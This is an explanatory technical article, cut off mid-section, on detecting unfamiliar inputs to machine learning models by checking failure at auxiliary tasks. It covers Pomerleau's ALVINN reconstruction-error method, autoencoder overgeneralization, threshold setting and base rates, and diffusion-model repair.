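# Anomaly detection through failure: auxiliary tasks that a learned system should fail on unfamiliar inputs

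## How failure at a second task can reveal an unfamiliar input

Anomaly detection is the search for inputs that do not fit an established pattern of normal data, such as fraudulent payments or faulty parts. It can also warn an operator that a machine learning model has received an input unlike anything in its training data. One way to get this warning is to give the model an auxiliary task in addition to its main task, which might be steering a car or classifying photographs. A program checks the result of the auxiliary task automatically at run time. If the model does the auxiliary task well only on inputs like its training data, failure at that task is a sign of an anomaly.

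Operators need a warning about unfamiliar inputs because a trained model returns an answer for any input of the right format. Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs of cats and dogs. Its last step, softmax, turns its raw outputs into a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which always add up to 1. Given a photograph of a house, the classifier will still label it a cat or a dog. This design assumes that no classes exist except those in the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The resulting errors can be hard to notice because a neural network can deliver a wrong output with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

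Recent models that answer questions about pictures behave similarly. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave models the questions without their pictures. In one condition, most models still answered confidently 90 to 100 percent of the time, based on images that did not exist. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests this happens because the training data never contain a question whose image is missing, so training does not determine what a model does in that case.

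### Terms and measures

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The boundary is not always obvious. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a self-driving car for the European market that has to read traffic signs. They count a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the car's designers planned for, as OOD for the model. They also count a rare European sign as OOD, even though it is within those conditions, because it may be so scarce in the training images that the model never learns it.

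An OOD input is "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as near and pictures of handwritten digits as far. Detectors now do well on far inputs but, according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), worse on near ones, which activate much the same features inside a network as normal inputs do.

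However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are unsafe. They would rather judge a monitor by the incorrect predictions it catches.

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher when the input looks less familiar, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of anomalies that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Some papers swap these names. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" there is a missed anomaly. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses "false negative"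 for a normal input that the detector flags.

Researchers usually report the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

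Two established kinds of detector do not use an auxiliary task. A confidence-based detector flags inputs for which the main model's output is uncertain, for instance because the largest softmax probability is low. It requires no retraining, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data. A density-based detector flags inputs to which a model of the training data assigns low probability density, often with $-\log p(x)$ as the anomaly score. That model is hard to get right because the true density of complex data is usually unknown.

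### The recipe

Detection through an auxiliary task follows four steps:

1. Choose a task whose correct answer a program can produce without human labels.
2. Train a model on this task, using normal data only.
3. For each new input, let the model attempt the task and measure its loss, a number that grows with the error.
4. Flag the input if its loss lies above a high quantile of the losses on held-out normal data, meaning normal data that played no part in training.

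Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Anomaly Detection Using Self-Supervised Multi-Cue Tasks*, use a jigsaw puzzle, among other tasks. A program cuts each training image into pieces and shuffles them, and a network learns to predict where each piece came from. The program records the order, so nobody has to label the images. A three-by-three puzzle has 9! = 362,880 possible orders, too many to treat as separate classes, so the network predicts each piece's position separately, which takes only 9 × 9 = 81 outputs. For a new image, the program shuffles the pieces in several fixed ways and measures how well the network recovers their positions. In video surveillance, the most common auxiliary task is rebuilding the input, according to the review *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024). Another is predicting upcoming footage, on the assumption that normal events are predictable.

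In symbols, let $t(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ the attempt of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss function. The anomaly score is then

$$s(x) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, t(x)\big).$$

The method works only if the loss is low on new normal inputs, so that the detector doesn't raise false alarms, and high on anomalies, so that it doesn't miss them. A program must also be able to obtain the correct answer $t(x)$ at run time. This last requirement is why the method needs an auxiliary task. A steering network's error can't be measured on the road, because nobody is there to supply the correct steering angle.

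### What training leaves open

Training works directly towards low loss on normal inputs. It adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss on the $n$ training inputs small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, t(x_i)\big).$$

If the training set is large and varied enough, the loss will also be low on new inputs from the same source, and engineers can confirm this on held-out data. But the training loss includes no anomalies, so two models can reach the same loss while one fails on every anomaly and the other on none. Nothing in the procedure selects the one that fails. Jézéquel and colleagues call failure on anomalies the "main assumption" of the approach.

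The assumption that a system will fail at the second task on unfamiliar inputs can be wrong. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) studies autoencoders, networks that compress an input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. If the normal data all lie on the diagonal of a plane, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), a linear autoencoder can compress each point to a single number, its position along the diagonal, and rebuild it perfectly. Given (3, 1), it returns the nearest point on the diagonal, (2, 2), and the error reveals the anomaly. Given (1000, 1000), it returns (1000, 1000) with no error, although no training point is nearby.

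The general proof is short. A trained linear autoencoder rebuilds a centred input $a$, written as a row of numbers, as $aVV^T$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that the model has kept. Any input of the form $a = cV^T$ comes back unchanged, because $V^TV$ is the identity matrix:

$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a.$$

Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, such an input can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. In experiments on small artificial datasets, Bouman and Heskes also found that nonlinear autoencoders reconstructed some inputs far from the data almost perfectly. They report failures to detect anomalies in real images too.

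Success at the auxiliary task on unfamiliar inputs is called overgeneralization, and it produces false negatives. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes it geometrically. A model that learns to rebuild several groups of normal inputs may also learn to rebuild mixtures of them that belong to no group. In the paper's example, the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 are normal. An 8 gives a large reconstruction error, but a 1 can pass as normal because the model can rebuild it from strokes it learned for the normal digits. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which a model with too little capacity keeps only what the groups share, rebuilds normal inputs badly and so raises false alarms.

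The choice of task therefore matters. Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021) suggest as a rule of thumb in *Fine-grained Anomaly Detection via Multi-task Self-Supervision* that the task should be neither too hard nor too easy. The network fails on everything if the task is too hard, and if it is too easy, the network can solve it using very general visual features that anomalies share. Recognising whether a program had shifted an image up or down proved too easy. On photographs of 200 bird species, with one species at a time as the normal class, recognising shifts and rotations gave an AUROC of 0.776, a jigsaw task gave 0.785, and combining the two gave 0.832. This gain came from trial on particular data, and the rule of thumb cannot be used to predict which task will suit which anomalies.

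Including some anomalies in training can only partly enforce failure on anomalies in general. Yamaç and colleagues distort normal inputs and penalize the model for reproducing the distortion, but their guarantee covers only the kinds of distortion they sample. Valdenegro-Toro similarly objects that a classifier trained on examples of OOD data tends to work on the datasets it learned from and fail on other OOD data, which is practically endless.

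### Natural, arbitrary and secret answers

Auxiliary tasks differ in where the correct answer comes from, and this affects how easily a system can succeed for the wrong reason.

For some tasks, the correct answer comes from the input itself or from a known change to it. The simplest example is rebuilding the input, which a driving network did in 1992 with its view of the road. Another is solving a jigsaw made from the input. The result is easy to check because the program already has the original. The drawback is that a general skill can be enough to succeed on unfamiliar inputs, as when a network has learned to copy any picture.

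The second task can have an arbitrary answer with no meaning outside the test. In random network distillation (RND), engineers take a network with fixed random weights, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and train a second network to produce the same numbers on normal data. The anomaly score is the second network's error. Running the random network gives the right answer for any input. General knowledge about images helps less here than in reconstructing an image, but the second network may still copy the random network accurately on inputs unlike its training data.

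The second task can be to repeat a secret key, a string that the checker has but the author of the input does not. A program then searches the output for the key. Secrecy matters when the anomaly is a deliberate attack, because an attacker without the key cannot write the correct answer into the input.

### Setting the threshold

Whatever the task, someone has to decide how high a loss is too high. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a method with a guarantee. Compute the loss on $n$ held-out normal inputs and sort the results from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false positive rate $\alpha$, use as the threshold the loss in position

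$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha$ = 1 percent, that is the 991st loss. A new normal input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only the top 10 places lead to a flag, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1 percent.

That figure is an average over possible held-out sets. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in this example, calculated from the formula in the same source. The guarantee also no longer holds if normal inputs change after calibration, for example if engineers collect their calibration images in the morning and run the system in the afternoon. The guarantee covers only the detector's false alarms, and the number of anomalies it catches depends entirely on the score.

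Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the detector catches 90 percent of anomalies and flags 1 percent of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are anomalies, of which the detector flags 900. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Only 900 of 10,890 alarms are real, or about 8 percent. In general, with a share $\pi$ of anomalies, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $\alpha$, Bayes' theorem gives

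$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Catching every anomaly would raise the share of real alarms only to about 9 percent. Changing the false positive rate has far more effect:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
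| 0.01% | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

The 5 percent row corresponds to a threshold that passes 95 percent of in-distribution data, which *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* mentions as a common choice in research. The lower rows are somewhat optimistic, since a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer than 900 anomalies. These rows also require more held-out data. At 0.1 percent, with 1,000 inputs, the threshold is the highest loss among them, and at 0.01 percent the method needs at least 9,999 inputs.

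Axelsson (1999) worked through the same problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined an installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

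The AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it compares one anomaly with one normal input however rare anomalies are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that the AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are scarce, and recommends a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. For safety requirements, Hodge and colleagues ask developers to specify a false positive rate at a stated detection rate. To estimate how many alarms will be real, an operator also needs the frequency of anomalies, which is often a guess, as it was in Axelsson's calculation.

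## A driving network that rebuilds its view of the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early system with an auxiliary task, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its networks learned from images recorded while a person drove, and learned only the kind of road in those images. At a fork, or on a street with more lanes, the network still produced a steering direction, but it was likely to be wrong. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau (1992) gave the network the auxiliary task of rebuilding the camera image, and used the accuracy of the rebuilt image to estimate how far to trust the steering.

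### Two outputs from one hidden layer

The original network had 960 input units, one for each pixel in a coarse 30-by-32 image of the road. These fed a much smaller layer of hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The hidden layer is too small to hold every detail of the image, so during training it comes to encode features that recur across images, such as the position of the road's edges and lane markers.

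Pomerleau added 960 more output units, connected to the same hidden units. Each new output's target was the value of the matching input pixel. He trained the network on both tasks at once with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the camera collected several hundred images.

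On a new road, a single pass through the network produces a steering direction and a rebuilt image. A program then computes the correlation between the actual image $I$ and the rebuilt image $R$:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}.$$

The bars denote averages over all pixels, $IR$ is the pixel-by-pixel product, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the pixel values. The correlation is 1 if both images have the same pattern of light and dark, and −1 if one is like a photographic negative of the other. The reconstruction error is $1-\rho$, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

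Pomerleau used correlation instead of the more obvious Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, because the mean and variance of the two images can vary even when the road is familiar. Suppose three pixels have brightness (1, 2, 3) and the network rebuilds them as (3, 5, 7). The pattern is right and only the overall brightness and contrast are off, so the correlation is 1, but the Euclidean distance is √29, or about 5.4. If the network instead rebuilds them as (2, 2, 1), the distance is only about 2.2, but the values fall where they should rise, so the correlation is −0.87. However, correlation misses any anomaly that shows up only as the wrong brightness or contrast in the rebuilt image.

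Pomerleau had first tried to do without the extra outputs. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes running the ordinary steering network backwards to recover an image. This was difficult because different views can require the same steering. He trained a network on two artificial images that showed the road in different positions but both required driving straight ahead. The hidden units responded identically to both, so the recovered image showed both roads on top of each other. Training the network to rebuild its input solved this, because the hidden units then had to distinguish the two images.

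### Results on the road

The main test was a quarter-mile drive along a road that began as a single lane, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. At each point Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, the difference in curvature between the turn the network proposed and the one a person made. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. On views like those in training, the network rebuilt the image closely and steered accurately. At the fork and on the two-lane street it did neither, and the image it rebuilt at the fork contained two overlapping roads.

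This was one drive, and consecutive road images are far from independent. Much of the correlation probably comes from the fork and the two-lane street, where both errors rose together. It is less clear how well the score ranks more ordinary stretches. When Pomerleau recovered the image by running the network backwards from its hidden layer, the correlation with steering error was only 0.76. One peak in reconstruction error came at a left turn sharper than most in training, although the network steered correctly there.

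A simpler check without an auxiliary task did almost as well. Pomerleau had trained ALVINN to produce a smooth bump of activity centred on the right steering direction, so he could measure how far the actual output was from the nearest ideal bump. On the same network, this distance correlated with steering error at 0.90. He expected the output's shape to overstate reliability in some unfamiliar situations, and reconstruction error to understate it when the unfamiliar part of a scene was irrelevant to steering. He suggested that combining the two measures might give the most accurate estimate.

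The van drove faster when the reconstruction error was low. The error also helped locate the van on a rough map. If the map showed an intersection ahead, a sudden rise in the error indicated that the van had reached it.

Pomerleau also used the reconstruction error to choose between networks. He ran several in parallel, each trained on a different type of road, and the one with the lowest error steered. The networks trained on one-lane and two-lane roads each had a low error on their own type of road and a high error on the other. This system drove the van on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

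Other researchers at the time trained an additional network to weight the specialist networks. Those weights are only relative, so the system produces an answer even if none of the specialists suits the road. Reconstruction error can be judged for each network separately. If it is high for all of them, engineers know they need to train another, which they can add without retraining the rest. However, picking the network with the lowest error assumes that errors are comparable across networks, which they may not be if some roads are easier to rebuild than others.

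The rebuilt image can also show which part of a scene is unusual. When a network trained on unbroken lane markings received an image with a gap in the right-hand line, it filled in the gap. Subtracting one image from the other made the gap stand out. Pomerleau thought a program might use this to recognize an exit ramp, but he had not tried it.

### Why the network fails on unfamiliar images

Pomerleau explained the method through principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. He cited a proof by Baldi and Hornik that a linear autoencoder with $N$ hidden units learns to represent the first $N$ principal components of its training set. No other set of $N$ linear features reconstructs the training images with lower squared error, but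 these features are optimal only for images from the same source. ALVINN's hidden units were nonlinear, so the proof does not strictly cover them, although Cottrell and Munro had found in experiments that similar networks learn nearly the same directions.

A network with two pixels and one hidden unit shows how this works. The training images are (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which lie on a diagonal like the normal data in Bouman and Heskes's example. They vary only along (1, 1), so the first principal component, scaled to length 1, is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden unit stores one number, $z = x \cdot v$, and the network rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = zv$.

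For the input (3, −3), $z = (3-3)/\sqrt{2} = 0$. The network returns (0, 0), and the squared error is $3^2 + (-3)^2 = 18$. For (30, 30), $z = 60/\sqrt{2}$ and the network returns (30, 30), so the error is 0, even though this input is 15 times as far from the centre as any training image.

With $d$ pixels, let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be all the principal components in order of variance. For data centred on zero, the squared error is

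$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=N+1}^{d} (x \cdot v_k)^2.$$

The sum includes only the directions that the network discards. Normal images hardly vary in those directions, so a large value there suggests an anomaly. Because the sum leaves out the directions that the network keeps, it has the weakness that Bouman and Heskes analysed.

ALVINN's pixel values lay between −1 and 1, so it could not receive inputs as extreme as (30, 30). The more realistic risk for such a network is an unusual combination of familiar features. The fork was a mild case, in which the network partly rebuilt both roads, but not well enough to hide the anomaly.

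Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A network with more hidden units discards fewer directions in which an anomaly can show up. Training on more varied roads creates a similar problem, because the network then needs more hidden units to rebuild normal images well.

### Earlier uses of reconstruction error

Statisticians were already using this kind of error in quality control. In *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), Jackson and Mudholkar proposed tests for outliers based on residuals, the differences between an observation and its reconstruction from a reduced set of principal components. In process monitoring, the sum of the squared residuals became known as the Q-statistic.

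Westerhuis and colleagues (2000) describe using Q, the squared reconstruction error, together with a D-statistic. D measures how far a new observation lies from the centre of the normal data in the directions that the model keeps, relative to the normal spread. In the two-pixel example, the training images have a variance of 5 along the diagonal. The input (3, −3) has a Q of 18 and a D of 0. The input (30, 30) has a Q of 0 but a D of 1,800/5 = 360, so D detects an anomaly that reconstruction error misses. A model of the data's probability density would also detect it.

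In neural networks, the idea goes back to the novelty filter, which subtracts a network's reproduction of a pattern from the pattern itself. Later researchers trace this filter to Kohonen and Oja's *Fast adaptive formation of orthogonalizing filters and associative memory* (1976). *Dynamical behavior of autoassociative memory performing novelty filtering for signal enhancement* explains that subtracting a familiar pattern's reproduction leaves almost nothing, while any anomalous part of a pattern stands out. Pomerleau does the same subtraction with the rebuilt road image and the actual one.

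### Shared or separate hidden units

Using the same hidden units for both tasks could make the steering worse, because rebuilding the whole image requires the units to encode features that are irrelevant to steering. Pomerleau saw no such effect in his tests, and he cites a finding by Gluck that rebuilding the input often improves how well a network generalizes. He proposed giving each task its own hidden units if interference became a problem, but he did not know whether reconstruction error would still predict steering errors with separate units.

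With separate hidden units, the reconstruction error measures only how closely an image resembles the training images. This is informative about steering because the steering network learned from the same images. If the two tasks share hidden units, the error also depends on the internal representation used for steering. When that representation leaves out a second lane, for example, both outputs can be less accurate.

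But sharing a layer does not guarantee that the tasks are closely linked. Pomerleau repeated his experiment with the two artificial roads on a network that had the extra outputs. Two of its hidden units learned to distinguish the images, but their weights to the steering outputs were close to zero, so the network had partly separated the tasks. Such a network could rebuild an image well and still steer badly.

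### A robot with a cautious fallback

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used separate networks for the two tasks. On their model race car, which drove through hallways, one network predicted collisions from camera images. The other, an autoencoder, learned to rebuild the training images. When the autoencoder's error on a new image was too high, the car stopped using the collision network and switched to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on learning.

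The score was the mean squared error over all pixels, and the threshold was the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. An earlier detector by Japkowicz and colleagues had based its threshold on the largest training error, which a single odd image can distort. A percentile avoids that problem. However, an autoencoder usually rebuilds its training images somewhat better than new ones, so the actual false positive rate was probably above 1 percent.

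In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50 percent faster than under a safe baseline policy. In unfamiliar ones, it drove cautiously and collected images for further training, which it labelled without human help. Richter (2017), in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, reports that the system could therefore start with no training and become familiar with more types of environment over time. A false alarm only slows the robot, whereas a missed anomaly can cause a crash, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for raising an alarm.

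Autoencoders are still among the most common novelty detectors built on a learned model, according to *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025). But hallways are unusually uniform, and Richter and Roy expected pixel-by-pixel error to work poorly on more varied images. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) tested the same kind of detector on images from real roads in California. The detector's reconstructions were blurry for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which made the two hard to tell apart.

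Chen and colleagues argued that a detector should ignore details that don't matter for steering, such as the shape of clouds. They computed which pixels most influenced the steering network and trained the autoencoder to rebuild a map of those pixels instead of the photograph. They also replaced squared error with a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.7 on new images from the same roads and almost 0 on images from an indoor track for model cars. The detector flagged all 500 indoor images, but these were very different from a California street.

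McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, raise the same objection using the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling gives a large reconstruction error even though the robot can avoid collisions just as well beneath it. In their experiments, reconstruction error gave a poor trade-off between avoiding crashes and letting the robot drive itself. Their own method uses a model to generate several familiar-looking versions of each image and checks whether the collision predictions for these are uncertain.

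In a later paper, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), Chen and colleagues trained a detector to predict the steering error from the steering network's internal activity. It detected manipulated images better when it learned alongside the steering network than when it learned afterwards. Its training did not alter the steering network, so it could not cause the interference that worried Pomerleau. However, this detector no longer relies on failure at an auxiliary task, because it outputs an estimate of the steering error, which nobody can check on the road.

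Reconstruction can also miss anomalies that are important to the main task. Richter and Roy had shown that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits could recognize letters as unfamiliar. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, reproduced this result and then left the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of the training data. The autoencoder still detected letters but missed 83 percent of the unseen digits, which look much more like the training digits than letters do.

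A classifier trained on the same seven digits had the opposite weakness. Rausch and colleagues treated an image as unfamiliar if the classifier gave no digit a probability above 99 percent. This test caught 86 of 100 unseen digits but only 31 of 100 letters.

They then combined the two models by having the classifier label both the original image and the rebuilt one, rather than comparing pixels, and flagged the image if the labels differed. They also reduced the autoencoder's middle layer from 50 units to 7, one for each known digit, and changed the sizes of the other layers. This detector made no mistakes on 100 known digits, 100 unseen digits and 100 letters, but that result is probably optimistic because they had chosen the layer sizes by trying them on the same detection problem.

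## Generative models that repair a damaged image

Detection by reconstruction is easiest when normal images are similar to each other and anomalies look very different. In a simple example from *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), a picture of a shoe has a higher reconstruction error than any of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. On more varied images, researchers found that deep autoencoders often reconstruct anomalies at least as accurately as normal images. One remedy is to make the auxiliary task harder by damaging the input and having a model trained on normal images repair it.

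### Anomalies that autoencoders rebuild well

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Denouden, Salay and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 0. The autoencoder rebuilt some other digits with less error than at least 48 percent of new zeros. A threshold low enough to flag those digits would also flag about half of the zeros.

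Sometimes an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies more accurately than normal images. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the anomalies. The AUROC was 0.025, so a random house number had a lower reconstruction error than a random CIFAR-10 image 97.5 percent of the time. When they trained on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.981.

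In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern and attributed it to texture. Autoencoders reconstruct images with simple textures well even when trained on quite different data, so they detect anomalies only when the anomalies are more complex than the normal images. Reversing the score would correct the first result but make the second one wrong.

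*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports that such a network, when trained on CIFAR-10, returns near copies of images of house numbers. Constraints meant to discourage copying did not help.

When an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies well, some researchers blame an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to pass any input through unchanged. Others reply that a narrow enough middle layer prevents this. Bouman and Heskes tested this with an autoencoder that compressed images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 to just two numbers. They searched the possible pairs of numbers, decoded one pair into an image, and fed that image back to the autoencoder. The image looked like none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image.

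Bouman and Heskes's experiment shows that a narrow middle layer does not guarantee that an autoencoder will reconstruct anomalies poorly. They constructed the anomalous image on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such anomalies occur in practice. The detection failures also depended on the random starting weights, and some appeared or disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Because normal data alone can't reveal these failures, Bouman and Heskes advise engineers to search for anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it.

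### The bottleneck dilemma

*Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) describes how an autoencoder's output for unfamiliar images changes as its bottleneck, the narrowest layer, widens. At the smallest widths, the output is noisy. With a somewhat wider bottleneck, the network turns every unfamiliar image into something like a normal one, which is what a detector needs. With a wider one still, the output can be a different image that is also unlike the training data. Denouden and colleagues point out that if the bottleneck is as wide as the input, the network can learn to copy any image.

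Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, compared bottleneck sizes on camera images from robots in tunnels, a factory and corridors. A wider bottleneck lowered the error on both normal and anomalous images, and a middle size of 16 units best separated the two. However, finding the best size requires labelled anomalies, which engineers usually don't have.

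When the researchers shrank each factory image to 64 by 64 pixels, the AUROC for mist was 0.95. When they instead cut 64-by-64-pixel patches from the full-resolution image, it fell to 0.10, meaning that mist usually scored lower than normal images. This is probably because a close-up of mist is smooth and easy to rebuild.

The best bottleneck also depends on the anomalies. Graham and colleagues narrowed an autoencoder's bottleneck by adding a layer. This raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.951 when the normal data were pictures of clothing and the anomalies were handwritten digits, but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.664 when the normal data were CIFAR-10 images and the anomalies were celebrity faces from CelebA.

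Detectors without an autoencoder face a similar trade-off. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) compared patients' medical measurements with those of the most similar healthy patients to detect diabetes. Detection improved as the number of measurements rose from one to the four most relevant, then got worse as four more were added, because differences in irrelevant measurements hid differences in the relevant ones.

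### Repair by a diffusion model

A model that repairs a damaged image has to combine what remains of the image with what it learned from normal data, because copying the input would leave the damage in place. A repaired normal image should therefore be close to the original, while a repaired anomaly should differ from the original and look more like the training data.

Graham and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used diffusion models, a type of network common in image generators. During training, a program mixes each image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

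$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The step $t$ typically runs up to 1,000. As it increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0, and the image gradually turns into pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to estimate $\varepsilon$. After training, a program can clean a noisy image by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it. This process generates a new image if it starts from pure noise, or repairs an image that is only partly noisy.

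Adding more noise lets less information through, like narrowing an autoencoder's bottleneck. Engineers set the bottleneck's width before training, but they can choose the noise level afterwards and use several levels with the same model.

The two-pixel network from the discussion of ALVINN can illustrate the effect. Its training images lay on a diagonal, with a variance of 5 along it and 0 across it. Suppose a program adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel. Along a principal component $v_k$ with variance $\lambda_k$, the best linear denoiser multiplies the noisy value by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)$. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

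$$s(x) = \sum_k \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\right)^2 (x\cdot v_k)^2 + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every input. Leaving it out gives these scores:

| Input | No noise | $\sigma^2 = 5$ | Very heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), normal | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| (1.5, −1.5), anomaly | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (30, 30), anomaly | 0 | 450 | 1,800 |

Without noise, the detector misses the anomaly (30, 30), as ordinary reconstruction does. With very heavy noise, the denoiser returns the average image (0, 0) for every input, so the normal image scores higher than the anomaly (1.5, −1.5). At the middle noise level, the detector catches both anomalies.

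### Adding noise and removing it

Graham and colleagues avoided choosing a single noise level by using 100. For each new image, their method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels, from slight to complete.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise from each version.
3. Compare each result with the original using two measures of distance, the mean squared error over pixels and a perceptual distance called LPIPS. This gives 200 numbers.
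4. From each number, subtract the average for held-out normal images at the same noise level, and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Average the 200 results to get the anomaly score.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs two images through an image-recognition network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. It is meant to agree more closely with human judgement than squared error does. For example, moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe's width hardly changes how the image looks, but the squared error is large because almost every pixel changes.

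The researchers tested 15 pairings of datasets of small images, some with flipped versions of the normal images as anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.032 for their plain autoencoder. Flipped images were harder to detect. The AUROC was only 0.582 for upside-down house numbers and 0.503 for mirrored faces, although mirrored faces are barely anomalous.

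They also used six types of medical scan, treating one type at a time as normal. The AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. The anomalies were very different from the normal data, for example a hand X-ray given to a model trained on head scans, so the result is little evidence that the method can detect subtle errors within one type of scan.

Each image required 5,050 runs of the network, even with a shortcut that skips most denoising steps. Using 25 noise levels instead of 100 reduced this to 1,225 runs and lowered the AUROC by only 0.006 on average. Graham and colleagues thought the method might suit medical imaging, where it is acceptable for a warning to take minutes, but not self-driving cars.

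### Masking patches and filling them in

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. They called their method Lift, Map, Detect:

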